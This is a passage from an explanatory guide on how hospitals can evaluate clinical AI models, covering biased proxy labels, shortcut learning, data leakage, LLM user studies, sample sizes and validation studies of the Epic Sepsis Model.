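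A hospital can look for this problem only if the records identify the group. Developers sometimes merge small ethnic groups into "other", or drop patients who don't fit the categories on a form. The recommendations therefore include reporting the share of patients whose details are "unknown" or "other", and naming any group known to be missing, with the reason. Some absences are harmless, such as the lack of adults in a set of children's X-rays, if nobody uses the set to assess adults.

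### What the label measures

Each training record has a label, which is the answer the model learns to predict. Ideally the label comes from the reference standard, but developers often use something easier to obtain, such as a billing code. If this substitute differs from the truth in a consistent way, the model learns that error too.

The best-known example is an American algorithm that selected patients for extra care, including more attention from nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that it predicted each patient's medical spending for the next year, although hospitals used it to find the sickest patients. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims but not race. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients above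 the 97th percentile of risk automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

The researchers had both the scores and the medical records, so they could compare the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and more severe kidney failure. A vendor checking the algorithm's accuracy against cost would have found almost nothing wrong, because it was well calibrated as a prediction of cost. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

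The two results are consistent because the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, transport, distrust and doctors' behaviour contribute to this gap. Leaving race out of the data could not help, because the spending already differed by race.

To measure the effect, they simulated a correction. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. Black patients' share of those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation showed the size of the gap, but no working model achieved that increase. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under a model that predicted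 total cost and 26.7% under one that predicted chronic conditions.

Choosing cost had some justification, because the programme was partly meant to save money. The highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all spending under the new cost model but 12.1% under the model of chronic conditions. A hospital that changes the label from cost to chronic conditions therefore loses some ability to find expensive patients, and its clinicians and managers should make that choice openly.

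Doctors' review did little to correct the error. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients predicted to have the most conditions in each band. A likely reason for failures of this sort is that clinicians see one patient at a time and so cannot judge a system's calibration across a population, as *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out. This is a serious problem for case-by-case approval as a safeguard, because a doctor can check each patient's chart carefully and still not notice that other patients were left off the list.

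Since 2019, researchers have developed ways to look for bad labels. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method called AEquity, which its developers applied to the same problem of cost and illness. They report that 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, were enough to identify which label would produce the least bias. The method can compare only labels that are already in the data, so it would not help a hospital that had only billing data. According to *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, researchers have not agreed on a quantitative method for routinely checking whether models in use produce biased results.

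Without such a test, a hospital can ask what had to happen before a patient received a positive label. To be labelled "readmitted within 30 days", a patient had to fall ill again, reach a hospital and, in many datasets, return to the same one. A patient who died at home or went to a different hospital may therefore be counted as a success, along with those who recovered.

### Predictors that give away the answer

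A model can also score well by using information that would not be available, or would not mean the same thing, when it has to make the decision. In records of past patients, an order for antibiotics can predict sepsis because doctors order them when they already suspect it. Similarly, doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and many X-rays of collapsed lungs in a widely used public dataset show the tube. A model trained on them may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. In an emergency department, where patients have not yet been treated, it could then miss collapsed lungs in the people who most need help.

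Other predictors reflect how often a person sees a doctor. The checklist mentioned above cites a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. None is relevant to stroke, but people who use a lot of health care are more likely to have them on record. The model may therefore work worse for people who rarely see a doctor.

If a model uses patient records, the hospital can ask for a list of its predictors and when each becomes available. The hospital can reject any that staff normally record after the diagnosis, then ask for the model's accuracy without them. A model that uses images has no such list, so researchers need to find out indirectly what it uses.

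### A pneumonia model that recognised hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, did this with 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers trained a neural network on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai together, then tested it on new patients from both and on the Indiana images, which were not used in training.

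| How the X-rays were scored | Test X-rays | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| By the network | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | 0.931 |
| By the network | Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| By the network | NIH only | 0.733 |
| By the network | Indiana | 0.815 |
| By the hospital's pneumonia rate alone, ignoring the image | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | 0.861 |

The last row explains the first. More than 90% of the pneumonia X-rays in the combined data came from Mount Sinai, while about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would therefore usually put a patient with pneumonia above a patient without it. The network could rank images this way, since a similar network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most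 regions of the image contained enough information to identify the hospital.

A lower score in Indiana does not prove that the network was using the hospital as a shortcut, because the patients there differed in other ways. Zech and colleagues therefore built training sets in which only the pneumonia rates at Mount Sinai and NIH varied. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUROC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When they set the rate at 9.9% for Mount Sinai and 0.1% for NIH, so that knowing the hospital helped predict pneumonia, the AUROC rose to 0.899 at those two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

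Training a model at a single hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a neural network could tell inpatient X-rays from emergency ones without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The two departments used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored one set of images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

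The labelling rule for Mount Sinai's X-rays was also looser than the rule used at the other two sites. Software marked an X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The same image could therefore be labelled positive at one hospital and negative at another, and part of the difference in pneumonia rates may be due to labelling.

These networks were small by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence of how accurately today's models interpret X-rays. But a more capable network could learn the same shortcut at least as easily, because the shortcut came from an association between hospital and disease in the data. The same flaw appeared in early software for detecting COVID-19. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* reports that the comparison images for most published models came from a collection of X-rays of children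 aged 1 to 5. If the patients with COVID-19 were adults, a model could score well by telling adults from children.

Testing at another hospital exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. Chest tubes are standard treatment everywhere, so a model that relies on them could do well at ten hospitals and still be useless for patients who haven't been treated yet. Finding that error requires testing the model on untreated patients. A hospital buying a model should also ask for separate results from each test site. In the table, the network's combined score is much better than its score at either hospital alone, a warning sign that a buyer could notice without seeing any images.

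### How gaps in the records arise

Missing values in medical records are rarely random. Doctors order troponin, a blood test for heart damage, when they suspect a heart attack, so a missing result suggests that the doctor was not worried. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 emergency patients have the test, and that 40 of those tested and 8 of the other 800 are having a heart attack. A model trained on these records estimates a 1% risk for a patient with no result. If a clinic with no troponin test then uses the model on similar patients, nobody has a result, so the model predicts a 1% risk when 4.8% of the patients are having a heart attack.

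Developers often fill gaps in data with estimates (imputation). Replacing each missing troponin result with the average would make the 800 patients look more worrying than their doctors thought, while replacing it with a normal value would assume the doctors were always right. Alderman and colleagues recommend that the documentation state what proportion of the data is missing, why it is missing, whether this differs between groups, and how the gaps were filled. Groups can differ because, for example, patients who cannot afford to travel to appointments will have fewer results than others who are equally ill.

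Recorded values can also be wrong. Pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen through a finger, overestimate it in people with darker skin. Adding more of these patients to the training data would not correct the readings, so a dataset can have the right number of people from every group and still contain inaccurate measurements for some of them.

### Test cases that leaked into training

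A test measures how a model handles new patients only if the model was not trained on data from the patients it is tested on. The simplest leak occurs when one patient's records end up in both the training and test sets. The NIH collection contains 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 people, an average of 3.6 each. If the developers had randomly assigned 70% of the X-rays to training, then for a patient with four X-rays, one of them in the test set, there would have been a 97% chance that at least one of the other three was in the training set. The model might then recognise the patient's ribs or pacemaker instead of the disease. Zech and colleagues avoided this by assigning all of each patient's X-rays to the same set.

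Developers can also leak information by reusing a test. If 50 versions of a model are all right 90% of the time but make their errors on different patients, the best score among them on the same 200 test cases will be about 94% by luck. A vendor that reports this score overstates that version's accuracy, even though no test case entered the training data. Developers can avoid this by setting aside a final set of cases and using it only once.

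Researchers call the presence of test material in training data contamination. It is harder to rule out for large language models because they are trained on vast amounts of text, including much of the public web, where medical exam questions and published case reports appear with their answers. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, but 300 of the questions were in its training data and it got all of those right, its score on the other 700 is 86%. A company that builds a product on another firm's model may not know which questions were in the training data. A hospital can reduce the risk by testing on its own records from after the model's training ended, provided nobody has published them or sent them to the vendor.

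### Exam questions, tidy cases and real users

New exam questions would still be weak evidence about a system that talks to patients. Whoever writes a question or a vignette (a short written case) has already decided which facts matter and put them in medical language. The question usually has one correct answer and includes enough information to find it. A patient with chest pain may mention a recent argument, forget to mention a long flight and call the pain "heartburn". A system used in practice has to find out what is missing and recognise when it can't decide, and most exams test neither skill.

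In an Oxford-led randomised study, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios and asked them to work out what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used one of three language models, and others formed a control group. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024, later revised) reports that the models did well when they received the scenarios directly. But people who used them chose the right level of care no more often than the control group did, and were worse at identifying relevant conditions. Bean and colleagues traced the gap between the models' performance alone and their users' performance to the conversations, in which people and models exchanged incomplete information and people had trouble using the models' suggestions.

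A hypothetical example shows how much accuracy can be lost in conversation. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it has all the key facts and 30% of the time when it lacks one, and users supply them all in 60% of conversations. The model then gives the right advice 66% of the time. If users follow right advice 80% of the time, and never reach the right decision without it, only about 53% make the right choice. A better score on the written cases would raise the 90% figure, but users would still leave out key facts and not follow some of the right advice.

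The participants acted out scenarios, and people with real symptoms might describe them better, or worse if frightened. Newer models may also ask better questions, which is a reason to repeat the study with each of them. Medical training does not necessarily close the gap. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues with 50 physicians, those with access to a language model did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than those with conventional resources, although the model did well by itself. The trial used an earlier generation of models, but its design is still relevant. If software will take a history from patients and then act, as a prescription renewal system does, the test has to include patients answering its questions.

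### How many patients a test needs

Even good test data can be too scarce to support a conclusion. The number of patients with the condition that a hospital needs to estimate a sensitivity is roughly:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the expected sensitivity, d is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. For a sensitivity near 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.0025, or about 139 patients. All of them must have the condition, because sensitivity is measured only in patients who have it. If 3.3% of patients have it, the hospital needs about 4,200 patients to find 139 cases.

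An average for 4,200 patients is weak evidence about a small group within them. A group making up 5% of the patients would include about 210 people and 7 cases. To estimate the model's sensitivity in that group with the same precision, the hospital would need 139 cases from the group alone, or about 84,000 patients overall if the condition is equally common in the group.

| Aim | Cases needed | Patients needed at 3.3% prevalence |
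|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity within 5 points, all patients | 139 | About 4,200 |
| Sensitivity within 2 points, all patients | 865 | About 26,200 |
| Sensitivity within 5 points, for a group that is 5% of patients | 139 in the group | About 84,000 |

A margin of 5 points still leaves a fairly wide range. At a sensitivity of 95% the system misses 5 of every 100 patients with the condition, and at 85% it misses 15. Tests with fewer cases leave more doubt. The Indiana data in the pneumonia study contained 3,807 X-rays but only 39 cases. At the cut-off the researchers used, the network flagged 38 of them, a sensitivity of 97%, with a 95% confidence interval from 86.5% to 99.9%. Having so few cases also made it hard to tell whether networks trained at only one hospital did worse in Indiana.

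A small hospital might take decades to see 84,000 patients, but it needs only about 4,200 if it recruits them all from the smaller group, and several hospitals can share the work. It could also take 139 known cases from its archives, but the test would then omit patients whose illness doctors had missed. An archive sample with equal numbers of ill and healthy patients would also make the PPV look much too high, for the reason given earlier about prevalence.

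The hospital could also accept a wider margin for small groups. With 35 cases, about a quarter as many, the margin doubles to 10 points. Or it could divide the task, as Jia and colleagues propose, and not let the AI act autonomously on a small group's cases until the hospital has enough of them to test. That group would get slower service until then, so the hospital should set a deadline for collecting the cases.

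### What to ask the vendor to document

Most of these checks depend on information that only the developer has. The STANDING Together recommendations give hospitals a basis for requesting it. Of the 29 recommendations, 18 cover what dataset compilers should document and 11 how developers should use the dataset. The table adapts them for a buyer and adds questions about predictors and leaks.

| Subject | What the vendor should state | An answer that calls for more testing |
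|---|---|---|
| Origin | Which hospitals supplied the data, when and for what purpose | One hospital, or records that predate a change in treatment |
| Patients | Numbers by age, sex, ethnicity and other relevant traits, and which groups are missing | Few patients like the hospital's own |
| Label | Who or what assigned it, and what it stands for | Cost, or doctors' past decisions, in place of illness |
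| Predictors | When each one becomes available | Information that staff record after the diagnosis |
| Gaps | How much is missing in each group, why, and how the developers filled it in | One overall percentage |
| Separation | How the developers kept test patients out of training | A random split of images or visits |
| Results | Accuracy at each site and in each group, with the number of cases | A single combined figure |

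A vendor whose data are confidential can still describe them without sharing them, as Alderman and colleagues point out, though they recognise that openness can conflict with commercial interests. They want readers to treat missing documentation as a limitation of the data. A hospital should therefore count a blank cell in the table against the product until the hospital's own tests supply the missing information.

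The hospital also needs a full account of the study that produced the accuracy figure. The 2015 TRIPOD checklist listed 22 items that researchers should report about a model that predicts a diagnosis or outcome. *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)* says such rules are needed because reviews had repeatedly found studies that omitted important details, including the target population and the content of the model. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, updated the guidance to cover models that use machine learning as well as older statistical methods. A hospital can ask the vendor for a report that follows the updated guidance.

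A hospital can't use either standard to determine whether the data are good enough, and a vendor can accurately document a bad label. The Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used algorithms, including the one that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. The industry never hid its reliance on cost, and this information was available for years before researchers compared the scores with how ill the patients were.

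## Checking accuracy on the hospital's own patients

Even a vendor with complete documents can only report how its model performed on other hospitals' patients. To learn how well the model works on its own patients, a hospital has to test it on them, which is called local validation. This is one form of external validation, which means testing a model on patients from places or times not included in the training data.

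The Epic Sepsis Model shows why this matters. Its maker, Epic Systems, also makes the patient-record software that many US hospitals use. Every 15 or 20 minutes, the model uses each patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. Staff see an alert when the score reaches the hospital's chosen threshold. A clinician then decides what to do. This makes the model decision support, but its test results also help estimate what would happen if an alert started treatment automatically.

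### Version 1 at the University of Michigan

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals were using it when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), reported an AUROC of 0.63. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, including 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis, giving a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Only 183 of the 843 were patients who received antibiotics late, the group an alert could have helped most.

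Epic had claimed better accuracy. One of the study's authors said in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise. The disagreement was partly about how to design the test, and a hospital can avoid a similar internal dispute by settling the design before anyone sees a result.

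### Four choices to make before seeing results

The hospital has to set the outcome definition, the moment of prediction, the time horizon and the threshold before testing the model. Each choice can change the result a great deal, so trying several options and reporting the best would overstate the model's accuracy, as reusing test data does.

No single test confirms sepsis, so researchers define it by rules that a computer can apply to patient records. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three definitions to the same 198,494 encounters (emergency visits and admissions) at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States. They used the same scores each time, from version 2 of the model, trained on the health system's own records. Under Sepsis-3, the definition most common in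 research, 5,832 encounters involved sepsis and the AUROC was 0.89. Rules based on the US government's measure of hospitals' sepsis care gave 2,366 cases and an AUROC of 0.94. A third definition, designed for public health surveillance, gave 3,881 cases and an AUROC of 0.85. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, found that even small variations within Sepsis-3 can markedly change a model's measured performance.

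A hospital should choose the definition of sepsis that best matches the patients it wants to treat sooner, and check whom that definition leaves out. Researchers usually apply Sepsis-3 by looking for culture and antibiotic orders, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised counts as not having it. If the model flagged that patient, the flag counts as a false alarm. Doctors can look for such cases by reading a sample of charts.

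The timing of the prediction matters because version 1 used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and doctors place those orders when they already suspect sepsis. A test that includes scores from after the order counts the doctor's judgement as part of the model's accuracy.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect using data from 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. They scored version 1 three times, each time using fewer of its predictions.

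| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Those that also came before clinicians ordered any related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than chance. The middle row uses the kind of cut-off found in most studies, but it still overstates the model's accuracy, because in 85% of sepsis cases clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the model's data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

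Antibiotic orders don't explain the whole drop, since a patient's record also contains less information early in the stay. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used no clinicians' orders. When they excluded the later predictions, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while version 1's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Version 1's larger drop suggests that it depended on what clinicians had already done.

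The time horizon is the period after an alert within which sepsis must begin for the alert to count as correct. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied version 1 of the model in two emergency departments in Houston. With a six-hour horizon, the model had a sensitivity of 14.7% and a PPV of 7.6%. When they counted sepsis at any time during the stay, the same alerts had a sensitivity of 41.5% and a PPV of 31.4%. But in half the cases with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the sepsis had begun, so the higher figures included many alerts that were too late to serve as warnings.

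The hospital should choose the threshold using one group of patients and test it on a later group. The choice depends on how many missed cases the hospital can accept and how many alerts its staff can answer.

A written plan might read: "We will count sepsis in adults by the Sepsis-3 rules. We will use only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, cultures or lactate (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis). An alert is correct if sepsis begins within eight hours. We will set the threshold at the score that caught 60% of cases from January to March and test it on patients from April to June."

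### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and a hospital can tune it to fit its own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Georgia and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had tuned the model, and the researchers used the scores it produced in daily use. To compare the sites, they found the threshold at each site where the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

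| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median warning before clinicians acted | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

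MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a flagged patient was more likely to have sepsis in Oregon because 6.4% of test encounters there involved sepsis, compared with 1.8% at MetroHealth. A hospital that chose a product by AUROC alone would not anticipate how many of its alerts would be false.

The thresholds ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital can't safely copy another's setting. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, the model would no longer flag patients whose scores peaked between 14 and 36, and it would catch fewer than 60% of cases. Emory would catch more than 60% with Michigan's threshold of 14, but with more false alerts than its staff had planned for. The alerts would look normal at both hospitals, so staff would find the problem only by counting missed cases and false alerts.

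Thresholds differ partly because each site tuned the model on its own records and partly because the patients differ. Wong and colleagues found that version 2 did better at sites where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department and worse at the two large referral hospitals, whose patients stayed longer and had more complex illnesses. Similarly, Malcom reported in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that version 1 did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common. One threshold may not even suit a whole hospital. Dutta and colleagues found that the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all patients but 18 for those admitted from the emergency department.

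Wong and colleagues measured the model's warning time up to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, which they treated as the moment when clinicians recognised sepsis. The median warning ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan. These figures cover only the patients whom the model flagged correctly, and in Oregon at least a quarter of those patients had almost no warning. Where the median is 1.4 hours, a nurse who takes an hour to read an alert has typically lost most of the warning time.

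The exclusion in the last row of the table affects the sensitivity. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all cases. At Emory it caught about 54%. Doctors may recognise many of these early cases without help, but a hospital that expects the software to catch 60% of its sepsis patients will find that it catches fewer.

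### The case for version 2 and for local tuning

Version 2 is much better than version 1. Wong and colleagues ran both on the same patients, and version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its PPV at 60% sensitivity ranged from 7% to 14%. Version 2 also remained fairly accurate before clinicians acted, whereas version 1 had dropped to chance at Michigan. Dutta and colleagues likewise found no significant drop when they used only predictions made before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they used only those made before the first lactate order. According to Wong and colleagues, more than 100 organisations still used version 1 in August 2025, so the older results still applied to their patients.

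An alert can also help patients even if its accuracy is modest. Epic (2021) defended version 1 by citing an independent study in which its warnings led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. Epic has an interest in that conclusion, but the argument is reasonable because accuracy does not measure benefit to patients.

One weakness of the four-site study is that staff could see version 2's alerts. An alert might prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders count toward the definition of sepsis, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the switch to version 2, so a large effect is less likely.

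The evidence for tuning is less direct. The four sites compared a tuned version 2 with an untuned version 1, so their results can't show how much of the improvement came from tuning. A model plausibly does better when it has learned from the hospital's own patients and record-keeping, and Dutta and colleagues suggest this is why version 2 did as well at Mass General Brigham as in Epic's own tests. To measure the benefit, a hospital could run tuned and untuned copies of the same model on the same patients. It would also need to validate the model again after tuning, because tuning changes the scores and the old threshold may no longer suit them.

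### Counting patients or counting predictions

The AUROC also depends on what counts as one case. The model scores a patient about 96 times a day, so a five-day stay produces nearly 500 predictions. Researchers can combine these into one result for the stay or evaluate each one separately.

In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did both with the untuned version 2 at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals in the Boston area. The study covered 31,951 hospitalisations, including emergency visits, from a period when the hospitals ran the model without showing its alerts to staff.

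The AUROC was 0.86 when counted per hospitalisation. The researchers used each patient's highest score, taken from the eight hours before sepsis began for those who developed it and from the whole stay for everyone else. This method depends on who will develop sepsis and when, which clinicians can't know in advance. It also ignores false alarms that a patient with sepsis set off earlier in the stay. Most patients without sepsis had little time to set off a false alarm, because their typical stay was less than five hours, compared with nearly a week for patients with sepsis.

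The AUROC was 0.62 when calculated per prediction. For each hour of the stay, the researchers took every patient's highest score from the previous two hours, checked whether sepsis began within the next eight hours, and calculated an AUROC. They then averaged the hourly results. The AUROC dropped to 0.53, close to chance, when they also muted repeat alerts for eight hours, as many hospitals do to spare their staff.

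The methods give different results for a hypothetical patient whose score reaches 27 at 9:00, above the threshold of 25, and then drops. It rises to 31 at 15:00 and stays high, and sepsis begins at 17:30. Counted per hospitalisation, her case is a success for the model, because her score was above 25 in the eight hours before sepsis. Counted per prediction, the 9:00 alert is false, because sepsis began more than eight hours later, and the 15:00 alert is correct. With muting, the 9:00 alert blocks further alerts until 17:00. Staff then get half an hour's warning instead of two and a half hours, and they have already had an alert that morning that seemed wrong.

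Counting per prediction is closer to what clinicians see, because they have to judge each alert when it appears, without knowing what will happen later. If the hospital mutes repeat alerts, the test should do the same. Counting per hospitalisation better suits an action that staff take once per stay, such as putting a patient on a watch list. Even then, the hospital should use the first score above the threshold, since that is when staff would act. Tuttle and colleagues acknowledge that the per-prediction results depend on the time windows they chose, and that neither method is right for every purpose.

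Other researchers found better results per prediction. Wong and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 with a 12-hour horizon, and Dutta and colleagues reported 0.84 with an 8-hour horizon. Their hospitals had tuned the model, which may explain part of the difference. The method at Tufts was also stricter, because it compared only patients at the same point in their stay. Most sepsis begins soon after arrival, so if researchers pool all the predictions, a model can do well just by giving new arrivals higher scores. The Tufts comparison removes that advantage.

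### From percentages to alerts per day

A hospital can calculate the PPV by hand from a few published figures. At Tufts, 1,049 hospitalisations involved sepsis and 30,902 did not. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, sensitivity was 62% and specificity was 87.6%.

True alerts = 1,049 × 0.62 = about 650

False alerts = 30,902 × (1 − 0.876) = about 3,830

PPV = 650 ÷ (650 + 3,830) = 14.5%

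There were about six false alerts for every true one, and the model missed 399 cases. The study lasted 77 days, so the model would have flagged about 58 patients a day across the three hospitals, or 19 at each. If a nurse took 10 minutes to assess each patient, each hospital would need about three hours of nursing time a day to find roughly three patients with sepsis, which many hospitals might think worthwhile.

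But this counts each hospitalisation only once, while staff have to deal with every alert. Counted per prediction, the PPV at Tufts was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. For version 1, the PPV of 12% at Michigan means about eight flagged hospitalisations per sepsis case, but *Transforming sepsis management* (Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues, 2025) puts the burden at about 109 alerts per true case. Muting reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate. A hospital should therefore report alerts per day under the muting rule it plans to use, and how many sepsis cases those alerts catch in time.

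### Results for different groups of patients

The overall figures at Tufts don't reflect the large differences between age groups. The table shows the results of applying each group's published sensitivity and specificity to its number of patients.

| Age | Sepsis cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases missed | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 35% | 99% | 35 | About 60 |
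| 34 to 69 | 445 | 59% | 91% | 183 | About 1,430 |
| Over 69 | 550 | 67% | 68% | 181 | About 2,340 |

Patients over 69 made up a quarter of the hospitalisations but about 60% of the false alerts. The model missed almost two-thirds of the sepsis cases in patients under 34, though that group had only 54 cases, so the model's sensitivity for them could be anywhere from about 23% to 48%. A lower threshold for younger patients would catch more of their cases, and a higher one for older patients would reduce false alerts but miss more sepsis. The model performed similarly for men and women and across racial groups. Wong and colleagues also found no major disparities by race or sex beyond those explained by differences in sepsis rates.

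The hospital should also measure accuracy separately for patients in each care setting. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and fewer than 1 in 300 of those involved sepsis. The model could easily rank many of these patients below those with sepsis, which raised the overall AUROC but didn't help doctors decide which admitted patients to worry about.

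Collecting this evidence can be quick when a condition is common. By the sample-size formula given earlier, estimating a sensitivity near 62% to within 5 percentage points takes about 360 cases. Tufts had almost 14 sepsis cases a day, so it would have enough in about four weeks. The same precision for patients under 34 would take about 350 cases from that group, or roughly 16 months. Small hospitals would need longer, and many lack the staff to do the analysis. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quoted an editorial, published with the 2021 study, arguing that health systems must support data scientists who can evaluate such models.

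### If every alert started treatment

An automatic system would also need good calibration, as the earlier example of treating at a 15% risk showed. To measure calibration, a hospital can sort patients into ten groups by score and compare each group's average score with the share who developed sepsis. Epic's scores are not probabilities, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. When Dutta and colleagues treated the scores as percentages, the average error was about 5 percentage points, although only 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis. A hospital can correct this by replacing each score with the sepsis rate it has observed among patients with similar scores. It can then check the corrected risks on new patients.

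If every alert at the Tufts hospitals had started antibiotics, about 4,480 patients would have received them in 77 days. Of these, 3,830 did not develop sepsis, or about 50 a day, though some would have had infections that needed antibiotics anyway. These are rough estimates based on the count per hospitalisation, since treatment would start once per stay. The 399 patients whose sepsis the model missed would still have needed a doctor to notice it.

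The benefit would be earlier treatment for the other 650, for whom the median warning before sepsis began was two hours. Dutta and colleagues cite research that associates each hour of delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. If 10% of the 650 would otherwise die, and treating them two hours earlier prevented 8% of those deaths, the system would save about 5 lives. Needless antibiotics would cancel that benefit if they killed more than about 1 in 750 of the patients who received them. A PPV of 14.5% does not rule out automatic treatment, because a missed case of sepsis is much more dangerous than a typical dose of antibiotics.

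However, those assumptions favour the software. Doctors often start treatment before a patient meets the criteria for sepsis, so the system might save one hour instead of two, which would halve the number of lives saved. The association between delay and death may partly reflect other differences between patients treated early and those treated late. The calculation also leaves out kidney damage, resistant infections and allergic reactions that patients survive.

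Raising the threshold would spare some patients needless antibiotics, but it would also leave more patients with sepsis untreated. Dutta and colleagues found that even with local training, the model's PPV did not exceed 50% at any threshold, and few patients reached the highest scores. An automatic system using this model would therefore treat at least one patient without sepsis for every patient with it.

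## Running the system silently on live patients

A hospital can do most of the tests described so far with stored records. But those records are tidier than the data a system receives when it has to decide, so the next step is a silent trial, which some researchers call a shadow trial. The hospital runs the model on live patient data but hides its outputs from the people giving care. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes the lack of local evidence on performance, fairness and safety as a major gap in knowledge about clinical AI.

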